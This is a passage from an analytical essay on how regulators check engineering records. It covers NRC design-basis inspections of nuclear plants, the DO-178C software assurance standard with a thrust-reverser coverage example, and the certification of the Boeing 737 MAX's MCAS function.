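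Better writing alone would not have fixed this, because an engineer at Millstone might have had every relevant document on her desk without knowing that a change to one required a change to another. People usually learn how the documents fit together from colleagues, and this knowledge is closer to Collins's collective knowledge than a forgotten fact is. NRC staff also sometimes struggled to find a plant's licensing information in the agency's own records, which made it harder for them to check the operator's account.

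On 9 October 1996 the NRC wrote to the operators of every US power reactor. Its *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) gave them 120 days to explain, under oath, how they controlled changes to their designs and why they believed the equipment and procedures matched the design bases. The NRC estimated that each reply would take 400 hours.

The staff concluded from the replies that every operator had established programmes for maintaining its design bases. But they did not treat the operators' descriptions as proof that the programmes worked, and they chose some plants for inspection. *Completion of Staff Followup Activities* (Travers, 2000) reports that teams carried out special design inspections at 21 sites. Each team had an NRC leader and five contractors from engineering firms that design power plants. At each site, the team compared the calculations, drawings and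 modifications for one or two important systems with the safety analysis report.

The contractors generally had not designed the plant under review, but they did the same kind of work elsewhere. The NRC evidently thought that its reviewers needed some of the builders' professional skill, but it did not have to get that skill from the company under inspection.

The NRC carried out about 70 design, engineering and system inspections between January 1997 and August 1999, including these visits. It found that the systems it examined could generally do their jobs and that the operators' programmes were generally effective. But it took one enforcement action at its second-highest level of severity, against D. C. Cook in Michigan, for systemic failures in design control, testing and corrective action. Another nine plants received actions one level lower. From the written replies alone, a reviewer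 would have concluded that Cook, like every other plant, had a programme in place.

### What the inspections and reports found

In the 1980s and 1990s, operators had to notify the NRC when they found that a plant was outside its design basis. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, volume 14 of the NUREG-1275 series, counts more than 3,100 such reports from 1985 to 1997. The annual number rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997, when they made up 29 percent of all event reports from the country's 110 operating reactors.

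The plants probably did not suddenly become worse. The NRC found that the increases coincided with its inspections and enquiries, and that plants with more hours of engineering inspection generally reported more problems. Twenty plants reported none in 1997, and thirteen of those had received less inspection time than the median plant. When teams carried out thorough design inspections at four of the twenty, they found some potential problems. A clean record was therefore weak evidence of a sound design, because it could also result from limited inspection.

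Operators could name more than one cause for each problem. Of the 1997 reports, 70 percent cited design errors dating from the plant's original licensing, and only 14 percent cited later modifications. The inspections of the 1980s had raised the concern that operators were damaging good designs because they had lost the reasons for them. By 1997, most of the reports concerned mistakes that the original builders had made and the original reviewers had missed. The builders could not have told reviewers about errors they hadn't noticed.

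Rebuilding the record helped people find such errors. Operators attributed 113 of the 563 problems to a review of their design bases and credited the NRC directly with 41. The second figure probably understates the NRC's influence, since many operators were reviewing their designs because the NRC had pressed them to. Another 119 problems were found by chance, through faults or routine work. In 206 cases the operator did not specify what led to the discovery.

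Few of the errors were very dangerous. The study screened 449 of the design problems from 1997, leaving out those that involved earthquakes or fires because the methods for estimating such risks were too uncertain. It classed 22 percent as potentially significant for risk. The rest involved little or no risk, and in some the only fault was an incomplete analysis. The NRC also keeps a list of accident precursors, events that leave at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. Only three of the 1997 design problems made that list, but they accounted for three of its five entries that year.

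Older plants reported more design problems. In 1997, plants licensed by 1974 reported an average of 6.1 each, while those licensed from 1985 onward reported 3.6. The NRC attributed this partly to missing and less rigorous design information. At the 1990 meeting, Imbro had spoken well of Crystal River in Florida, which kept its plant information on optical disks so that engineers could look up any valve by its part number. But in 1997 Crystal River reported 37 design problems, more than any other plant. Close attention from inspectors accounts for some of the total, but a good filing system also does not ensure that the calculations in it are correct.

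### A design authority inside the operator

A utility still needs someone who understands the rebuilt files. Imbro told the committee in 1990 that utilities got into the most trouble when their engineering group lacked "design authority", meaning control over the plant's design. When the people running the plant day to day made the design decisions, they did so with other priorities in mind. The check valves in Arkansas were an example.

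Imbro wanted a utility to have people who knew enough to ask contractors the right questions, such as why they had done something one way and not another. He did not expect the utility's engineers to be able to do everything the original designers had done. Some of the stress and heat-flow calculations were so specialised that very few people could perform them. Knowing enough to question contractors is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and it is a much lower standard than being able to design a reactor.

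An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency made the idea a general recommendation in its 2003 report, INSAG-19. By then many of the companies that had designed the world's reactors had merged, shrunk or left the business. The group advised every operator to set up a formal design authority, a named body that understands the whole design, approves changes to it and keeps the knowledge of it up to date. The design authority may leave detailed knowledge of particular systems to "responsible designers", such as the original vendor, but it must know enough to oversee their work and remains responsible for the whole design.

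The recommendation implies that documents alone will not keep a plant safe for forty or sixty years. It also assumes that people who did not design the plant can learn to look after the design if their employer gives them the time, the records and the power to refuse a change. But an operator's design authority is not an independent reviewer, because it works for the company that loses money when the reactor is shut down. This is one reason to continue outside inspections. From 2000, the NRC's regular oversight included a design inspection of each plant, planned for every two years.

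### New rules and AI drafting

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to cut red tape and speed up the deployment of nuclear power. A year later, the NRC (2026) described the results as sweeping regulatory reforms and a series of licensing firsts. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, which the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* describes as the agency's first new framework for reactor licensing since 1989. According to the article, designs are expected to win approval in 18 months or less, which is less time than the NRC has spent on its unfinished review of Oklo.

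Applicants can use Part 53 or the older rules, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Both retain the safety analysis report. Part 53 places less weight on prescriptive design rules and more on the overall evaluation of safety, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Applicants must present a defensible safety case, an approach with roots in British nuclear regulation, and keep their risk analysis current throughout the plant's life.

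This change probably makes the builder's reasons more important to reviewers. If a rule requires every builder to assume the same release from the core, a reviewer can check the calculation without knowing much about how the builder thinks. But if the builder proposes its own accidents and methods, the reviewer has to decide whether those choices are sound, as the NRC was trying to do with the Aurora. Shorter deadlines give reviewers less time to ask builders for their reasons.

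On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures that, according to Power Magazine, includes changes to quality assurance and more alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The agency has also revised the oversight programme that included the design inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size" the programme and reflect the industry's high level of safety, Nuclear Engineering International reported. If inspectors spend fewer hours on engineering, operators will probably report fewer design errors, as they did in the 1990s, whether or not the designs have improved.

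AI may also change how the reports are written. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft system to draft the engineering and safety analysis reports that licence applications need, with people checking the drafts. In 2024 the NRC's staff had already listed possible uses for AI in the agency's own work. Software that can read an entire archive would help with some of the failures in this history. It could compare the refuelling procedures at a plant like Millstone with the safety analysis report and flag the contradiction, and it could do much of the searching that took up half the engineering hours on some modifications.

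Software cannot retrieve a designer's reasoning if the designer never recorded it. A language model asked to justify a leak rate of 0.1 percent a day will probably give a sensible reason, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it was the engineers' reason or was made up afterwards to fit the number. Companies could guard against this by linking each reason to a dated record or a named engineer, and by leaving a visible gap where they have neither. They would still lose something if their engineers stopped writing, because an engineer who has to explain the figure of 0.25 for the sprays may realise while writing that nobody has tested them with dirty water.

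## DO-178C and the documents behind airborne software

Suppliers of airliner software have to keep a record of nearly every step between what the aircraft needs and what the finished code does. These records follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in December 2011. DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, have been the main route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft since the 1990s. An outsider can use the records to check a program in great detail, but they contain much less about why the program's requirements are the right ones. The standard also gives few reasons for thinking that software built this way will be safe.

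### Levels, objectives and records

Before the standard applies, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft's systems works out the worst thing that could happen if the software misbehaved. The answer determines the software's level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. The NASA engineer Michael Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts them as follows, though other tallies give 62 for Level C:

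| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 63 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
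| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is a result developers must achieve, such as "High-level requirements comply with system requirements". The standard also describes activities for achieving each objective, but developers may use others if the regulator agrees.

Many objectives concern the developers' confidence that the software is correct. In a first sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, Holloway put 21 in the main argument that the software is correct, 36 in a supporting argument about confidence, and 14 in neither because they only set the context. Some of the extra confidence at the higher levels comes from "independence", which means that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. At Level B this applies to checking that the source code complies with its detailed requirements, among other checks. The verifier may work for the same company, so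 this is not outside review, but the requirement rests on the assumption that a competent engineer can judge code that someone else wrote.

The records begin with plans and coding standards. The developers then produce requirements, a design description and the code, followed by test procedures, test results, problem reports and a history of changes. Trace data link each requirement to its code and tests. At the end, the developers write a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares their work with the plans and describes the state of the finished software.

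The regulator normally receives only the main certification plan, an index of the exact software version and the Accomplishment Summary. The rest stays with the developer, where reviewers can inspect it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or a designee (a manufacturer's employee authorised to act for it) typically holds four reviews. The first covers the plans, the second takes place when there is enough code to sample, the third when there is enough testing to sample, and the fourth covers the finished product. At each stage reviewers pick some requirements, follow them through the files and question the engineers about what they find.

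Outsiders rarely see such files because manufacturers treat them as proprietary. An exception is NASA's *Guidance and Control Software Project Data Volume 4* (2008), part of a set of more than 1,000 pages on a program for landing a spacecraft on a planet. NASA had the program written under DO-178B as an experiment and never flew it. At the time, a newcomer could find no public examples, templates or courses showing what evidence a regulator expected. Knowing what to provide was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the people who knew could have written it down.

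The FAA now uses the NASA files to train people in auditing. Students search them for flaws, and NASA says there are "plenty of flaws to find" because novices wrote them. The exercise suggests that people can learn to find mistakes in a program's records without having helped write the program. It is an easy test, though, because an experienced supplier's files would probably have fewer and subtler mistakes.

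### One requirement from aircraft to test

An invented example shows how the records fit together. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and opening them in flight could be disastrous. Let A mean that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that a switch in the landing gear detects the aircraft's weight, and C that wheel speed is above 70 knots.

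| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The reversers must not open in flight |
| High-level software requirement | Permit opening only if the pilot has selected reverse and either the weight switch or the wheel speed indicates that the aircraft is on the ground |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set *permit* to true if A and (B or C), and otherwise to false |
| Source code | `permit := A and (B or C)` |
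| One test | With reverse selected, no weight on the wheels and the wheels still, *permit* must be false |

A reviewer can start from a requirement and check whether the developers implemented and tested it, or start from the code and look for lines that don't implement any requirement. A trace link shows only that the developers think two items belong together, so the reviewer still has to read both. Anyone who can read the notation can check whether the code matches the linked requirement, even without inside knowledge.

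The table doesn't give the reason one sign of being on the ground is enough. Requiring both would give better protection against a faulty sensor in flight. But after a gentle touchdown on a wet runway, the weight switch might close late, and the pilot would have to wait for reverse thrust. The designers presumably weighed these dangers against each other. A developer could meet the objectives for tracing and testing this requirement without recording how they did so.

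### What test coverage measures

Developers working under DO-178C write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that this measurement, called structural coverage analysis, checks the tests and is not itself a form of testing.

Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must produce both outcomes of every decision and must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For "A and (B or C)", four tests are enough:

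| Test | A: reverse selected | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels turning | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and they give different results. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. At Level B, the only requirement would be one test that gives true and one that gives false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough, and nobody would have to show that the wheel speed affected the result.

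Three conditions have only eight combinations, so the developers could test them all here. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests. The committee that wrote DO-178B wanted to explore the logic of Level A software fully but considered this impractical. Holloway reports that it settled on MC/DC as a compromise, after three aircraft programmes had adapted a method for testing hardware logic. A companion document to DO-178C explains this history, but for Level C it says only that covering every statement was "deemed satisfactory".

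Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement says "B or C". The wrong code passes all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC. Yet the code would block reverse thrust whenever the switch detected weight while the wheels were turning fast, as they do on an ordinary landing. Any sensible set of tests would include an ordinary landing, so the developers would probably find the mistake. But coverage would be 100 percent without that test, so finding the mistake depends on somebody having thought about landings.

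Coverage is better at exposing code that should not be there. If the programmers had left in a routine for opening the reversers in a hangar, and no requirement mentioned it, the tests might never reach it, and the gap in coverage would lead a reviewer to ask what the routine was for. Coverage can't reveal a function that nobody thought to require, because there is no code for the tests to miss.

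### Derived requirements

Designers often have to add behaviour that the system requirements don't mention. DO-178C calls these additions derived requirements, and developers must send them to the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment.

Suppose the programmers learn that the weight switch flickers as the landing gear compresses, and decide that the software should ignore the switch until it has stayed closed for 200 milliseconds. Nobody had asked for this delay. An aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels 14 metres in that time, which could matter on a short runway if the wheels are also slow to spin up. The programmers may not know how much runway the aircraft can spare, but the safety assessors can find out.

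A designer's choices are easiest for others to see at this point in the process. The standard also requires developers to check that the reason for each derived requirement is correctly defined, so the file should mention the flickering switch. It does not have to list rejected alternatives, such as fitting a better switch.

The procedure also suggests that builders do not always know best about safety. The programmers know why they added the delay, but its danger depends on facts about the aircraft that they may not have. Neither they nor the safety assessors can judge the delay properly until the programmers write it down, and to do that they must first recognise it as a new requirement. A programmer who regards filtering a noisy switch as ordinary good practice might code the delay under the existing requirement, and the safety assessors would never hear of it.

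### The missing argument

DO-178C is itself a design, but its text mostly doesn't explain why its objectives should lead to safe software. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reports on an FAA-sponsored NASA project to reconstruct the argument that the standard leaves implicit.

They divided the argument into conclusions, premises and "warrants", which are the reasons the premises are enough to support the conclusion. In the relief valve example, one premise is that thirty test valves opened at about 16 bar, and the conclusion is that the valve will protect the vessel. A warrant would have to give a reason to think that results from thirty new valves apply to an old one.

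Holloway and Graydon kept to the standard's wording wherever they could and did not guess at reasons it did not give. They began with Level D, where the main argument has two premises: that the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. The first premise is supported by checks that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent.

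The standard and its companion document don't explain why those checks are enough, so the warrant in the reconstruction is only that passing them "is sufficient for Level D software". Holloway and Graydon had to write similarly empty warrants for much of the standard. The two documents do give reasons in places, such as for testing on the actual aircraft computer.

The reconstruction also exposed several assumptions. The most important is that the system requirements already include everything needed for safety, so software that meets them is safe and the developers can concentrate on correctness. If the requirements are wrong, the developers may correctly implement a mistake. This distinction between correct and safe software is central to the case of MCAS, the flight-control function involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The standard also assumes that the safety assessors chose the right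 software level. If they assigned Level D to software that could destroy the aircraft, the developers could omit most of the checks and still comply.

Other assumptions concern the records, which are all supposed to be complete. However, no objective requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Developers must show that the requirements are "accurate", but the standard doesn't define that word. Companies report needing different amounts of work for approval, and Holloway and Graydon think this may be partly because inspectors demand different amounts of proof on such points.

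They took care to check that the reconstruction was faithful. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions closely, and nobody raised strong doubts when they presented it publicly. But they refused to guess, so an empty warrant shows only that the documents give no reason, and experienced engineers might still have a good one.

The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale for its objectives. Nearly all the objectives had general support, but members agreed much less about the reasons for them, and least of all about why a given objective applied at one level and not another. This suggests that the reasons are missing partly because the members had several and never settled on a single set. They could have recorded the competing reasons, which would at least have shown later readers where they disagreed.

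### Prescribed records or an explicit argument

Some regulators ask developers for a safety case, which engineers call an assurance case when it covers more than safety. In a 2013 study, Hawkins and colleagues compared this approach with following a prescriptive standard, working out how each would apply to the software in an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found a role for both, and concluded that an explicit argument helps explain how the evidence supports safety even when developers follow a prescriptive standard.

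There is a strong practical case for prescribed records. They pass on lessons from earlier projects, so a small supplier doesn't have to rediscover them. Every company works from the same list, which lets inspectors compare projects and makes it harder for a skilful writer to argue away an inconvenient test. Holloway could also point out in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. That safety record is impressive, but pilots, backup systems and the separate safety assessment all contributed to it. Holloway adds that if we don't know why the approach has worked, it is hard to predict whether it will keep working.

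The best reason to require an explicit argument is that the reviewer can see what the evidence is meant to show. In the reverser example, the developers would have to claim that one sign of being on the ground is enough and then defend the claim. A reviewer could challenge that claim directly, without first having to notice the question. An argument also adapts more easily to technology that a standard's writers never considered.

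Asking each company for an argument doesn't guarantee a good one. A company that had to explain why a few checks were enough at Level D would face a question that the standard's own committee could not settle. Critics of assurance cases also point out that regulators in older branches of engineering prescribe the methods for producing evidence in much more detail. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both people who think compliance is sufficient and people who build assurance cases while ignoring the experience behind the standards. Kelly considers it sensible to combine compliance with assurance cases.

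Holloway and Graydon found that they could not fully judge the reconstructed argument in the abstract, because whether three checks on the requirements are enough depends on what the requirements say and how thoroughly someone checked them. They take this as support for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. When they wrote, the FAA was developing a short list of "overarching properties" that companies could choose to demonstrate in place of the standard's many objectives.

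### Machine-checked proofs and learned software

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to show that a design or program has a stated property. In a machine-checked proof, a small, trusted program verifies every step. A proof that the reverser code computes "A and (B or C)" for all inputs would rule out the "exactly one" mistake, which the four coverage tests missed.

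Such a proof lets a reviewer rely much less on the builders, because the reviewer can run the checker without knowing who wrote the proof or how they found it. As with the VIPER chip, however, the reviewer also has to read exactly what the builders have proved. A theorem about source code may leave out the compiler that translates that code for the aircraft's computer, or assume that the sensors always work.

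A proof also can't show that the specification is right. The theorem about the reversers would still hold if 70 knots were a dangerously high threshold. For the formal methods supplement, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed only the part of the argument about requirements at Level D. It had the same form as before, with some added explanations and an assumption that formal notation is precise and unambiguous. Precision helps a reviewer understand a requirement, but the reviewer still needs knowledge of aircraft to decide whether the aircraft needs it.

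Machine learning makes this problem harder. The behaviour of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image depends on millions of numbers that a training program adjusted to fit example pictures. Developers can trace the training program to its requirements, but no requirement explains why a particular number has its value. Coverage also becomes almost meaningless, because a simple network carries out the same operations on every image, so a single photograph could exercise every statement in the code.

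In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. The agency's approach, which it calls learning assurance, extends developers' duties to the training data and the learning process. A reviewer could then ask, for example, whether the training pictures included snow-covered runways. This brings the safety assessment closer to the programming, since the choice of pictures partly determines what the system does. Holloway and Graydon had already wondered whether the two could remain separate as aircraft came to depend more on software.

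Proofs can help with learned software too, if someone can state the property precisely. A developer might prove that slightly brightening any image in a given set never moves the network's estimate of the runway's position by more than a metre. To prove that the network always finds the runway, the developer would first need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a runway, and nobody has managed to write that definition.

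## The certification documents of the Boeing 737 MAX

DO-178C's records show whether the software meets the requirements set by the aircraft's engineers. The aircraft's certification documents address what those requirements should be and how pilots will cope if the software goes wrong. The manufacturer's designees approve much of this material on the FAA's behalf.

### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

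Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that the FAA could hardly work any other way, because applying its rules requires judgements that the rules don't settle. In one test, engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine and must hit its most vulnerable point, which may be the leading edge of the fan blades in one engine and their roots in another. The FAA set the birds' speed at 200 knots, but critics wanted 250, the highest speed the rules allow at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird could be an easier test, because a blade probably takes the largest slice of bird at the worst angle at 200 knots, but the pilots' association doubted that too.

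Downer thinks that making such judgements well takes a familiarity with the design that FAA staff would lack even with unlimited money. Designees have this familiarity, since they typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, hold key technical jobs and work on the aircraft they assess. On this account, the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft. It cannot check most of the designees' findings, but it can judge whether they are competent and honest, and it hears a good deal of gossip about which engineers are careful.

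Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches grew by 330 percent, while its certification staff grew by 31 percent. The ratio rose from about 3 designees per employee to 11, and passed 30 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. Downer also cites an internal FAA review from 1989, which looked at the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400. FAA staff did not know the system well enough to help set the test requirements or check compliance, so they delegated practically all the work. Branches responsible for advanced computers delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of their test plans, while those in less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least.

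These figures show that delegation grew, but not that it was necessary. Staff who don't understand a new computer system may be too far from its design, or they may only need more colleagues and better training. Downer himself cites a 2004 audit in which 43 percent of 90 certification engineers had received little or no technical training that directly supported their certification work, a problem that more money could have fixed.

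Downer concedes that engineers who helped to build a system are unlikely to be its most impartial judges, and that market pressure probably affects how much risk a manufacturer will accept. But he writes that the FAA is likely to recognise when important people have serious doubts about a design, and the history of the 737 MAX is a test of that prediction.

### An addition to Speed Trim

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft from 1967. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To compensate, the company added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail,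 to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reported too high an angle of attack and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the history of MCAS through Boeing's emails and files. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, severely criticize both Boeing and the FAA but quote the documents at length.

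In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the new function. They warned in their notes that stressing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. A designee agreed to the plan.

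The description "addition to Speed Trim" was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system, but it gives a reviewer little reason to look further. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new, and the House committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications did so.

After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the flight controls. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they argued that MCAS should have been classed as novel because it used the stabiliser to change the force that pilots feel in the control column. If the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal record of how the regulator and manufacturer agree to apply the rules.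 None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

Boeing had built an earlier version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. A reviewer who had seen descriptions of both versions could have asked why the 737 MAX version had fewer safeguards.

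### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing's test pilots later found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version of MCAS that could act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 before. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

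Boeing says that it told regulators many times that MCAS had changed, and that FAA staff saw the new version working during test flights. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the documents submitted under them, to describe MCAS's wider role. An FAA pilot who watched MCAS work properly in flight would not have learned from that what it did when its one sensor failed.

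The lack of a manual entry on MCAS could also mislead pilots in flight. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted by the House committee, says that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its action for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

### Four seconds

Boeing's case for MCAS depended on pilots correcting a fault quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into an assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in the time allowed it would move

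4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome.

At the same rate, the stabilizer takes just over two seconds to move 0.6 degrees and about nine seconds to move 2.5 degrees. After the redesign, a pilot who needed ten seconds to respond would therefore face more than twice the movement that the assumption allowed for, and MCAS could then activate again. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

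The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for reaction time, but they found a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. In November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers put this in an internal requirements document in 2015 and repeated it in six updates by 2018. According to the House committee, Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

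The safety assessment had another weakness. Boeing classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that the probability was no higher than 1 in 10 million. It counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions at the time. The failure itself could then have a probability of 1 in 10,000:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the guidance gave the figure of 1 in 1,000 for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation. The discount is also reasonable only if the same failure does much less harm during the rest of the flight. Both accident aircraft were in the first minutes after take-off.

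People who had not designed the aircraft could question the reaction time and the calculation. The reviewers met for four weeks in total and spent two of those weeks on Boeing's certification files and related data. They also had briefings from Boeing and FAA staff, and they knew from the crashes which function to examine. FAA engineers looking at a whole aircraft in 2016 did not have that knowledge from the crashes.

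### What reached the FAA's specialists

Two safety assessments covered MCAS, and at first the FAA kept the right to approve both. Boeing submitted a revised stabiliser assessment in November 2016. The FAA accepted it the following month and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the flight control computer assessment because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

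The documents that FAA specialists did see were hard to use. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so Boeing's description of MCAS was spread among several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, while the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. According to the House committee, the FAA found no breach of the rules in its draft review after the Lion Air crash, but concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from the safety assessment alone.

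Those rules also made the sensors easy to overlook. For a derivative aircraft, the manufacturer had to examine each change and whatever the change affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the examination did not cover them. The rules did not require the manufacturer to examine unchanged parts that could affect a new function.

The FAA's small staff made a thorough search less likely. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's designee organisation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted two FAA technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work.

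| What reviewers needed to know | Where the knowledge was | Why it did not inform the decision |
|---|---|---|
| What MCAS did, its inputs and its limits | Several Boeing documents and briefings | Separate FAA groups received different pieces |
| The redesign of 2016 | Boeing's internal files and some communications with the FAA | Boeing did not update the certification plans |
| The test pilot's slow response in 2012 | An internal Boeing document | Boeing did not give it to the FAA |
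| Engineers' questions about faulty sensor readings | Emails inside Boeing | Colleagues dismissed them or did not investigate fully, and nobody told the FAA |
| How a surprised airline crew would respond to MCAS | Nobody had this knowledge | Nobody designed a human factors test of MCAS |

Very little of this was tacit knowledge. The closest thing to it was the experience an FAA engineer would have needed to recognize, from scattered pages, that several modest changes added up to a dangerous one. A complete description in one place would have made that experience less necessary.

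Some of Boeing's engineers did not understand the design either. In December 2015, a designee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, someone else who worked with the designees asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept operating. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. A good document might have informed Boeing's own engineers as well as outside reviewers.

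### Whether the crashes refute Downer

The designee who asked about the sensor had the close familiarity with the design that Downer considers essential, and asked the right question nearly three years before the first crash, but the FAA did not hear of it. Boeing's procedures required designees to try to resolve a problem within their own unit before taking it to the FAA. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation to their unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on designees. Delegation gave the FAA access to people who knew the design, but Boeing controlled much of what they passed on.

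Some of Downer's argument holds up well. He reported that aviation insiders accept that an aircraft could meet every standard and still be unsafe, which fits the FAA's failure to find any breach. His defenders could also say that the FAA was bad at judging people, and that it might have trusted designees' findings less if it had paid more attention to the pressure on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved and knows what it is delegating.

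The case gives less support to the claim that regulators cannot judge the technology themselves. The missing facts included the number of sensors, an angle and a reaction time, all of which an FAA engineer could have understood. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The review had the benefit of hindsight, but the FAA's specialists did challenge Boeing on other matters. In February 2019 they rejected Boeing's decision to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. FAA managers overruled them a week later, after Boeing appealed. The specialists may have been wrong about the foil, but they had formed their own technical view.

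The FAA also set up an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, as its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. The FAA evidently thought that people outside Boeing's design team could assess the system. But the team members were specialists with experience of similar work, so the case does not suggest that just anyone with the file could have evaluated it.

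### Why aircraft are easier to judge than reactors

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how anyone can predict failures as rare as those aviation rules allow. The paper predates the MAX crashes, but it helps to explain why the aircraft's paperwork looked reassuring.

Some aircraft systems must on average run for a billion hours between failures. A single test that long would take more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. If each of two independent parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is

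10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

The calculation is too optimistic if one event can disable both parts, as when a flock of birds disables two engines. Tests can also differ from real use in ways that nobody has noticed. Downer concludes that such methods cannot justify the confidence that regulators express, yet most airliners have been about as reliable as predicted.

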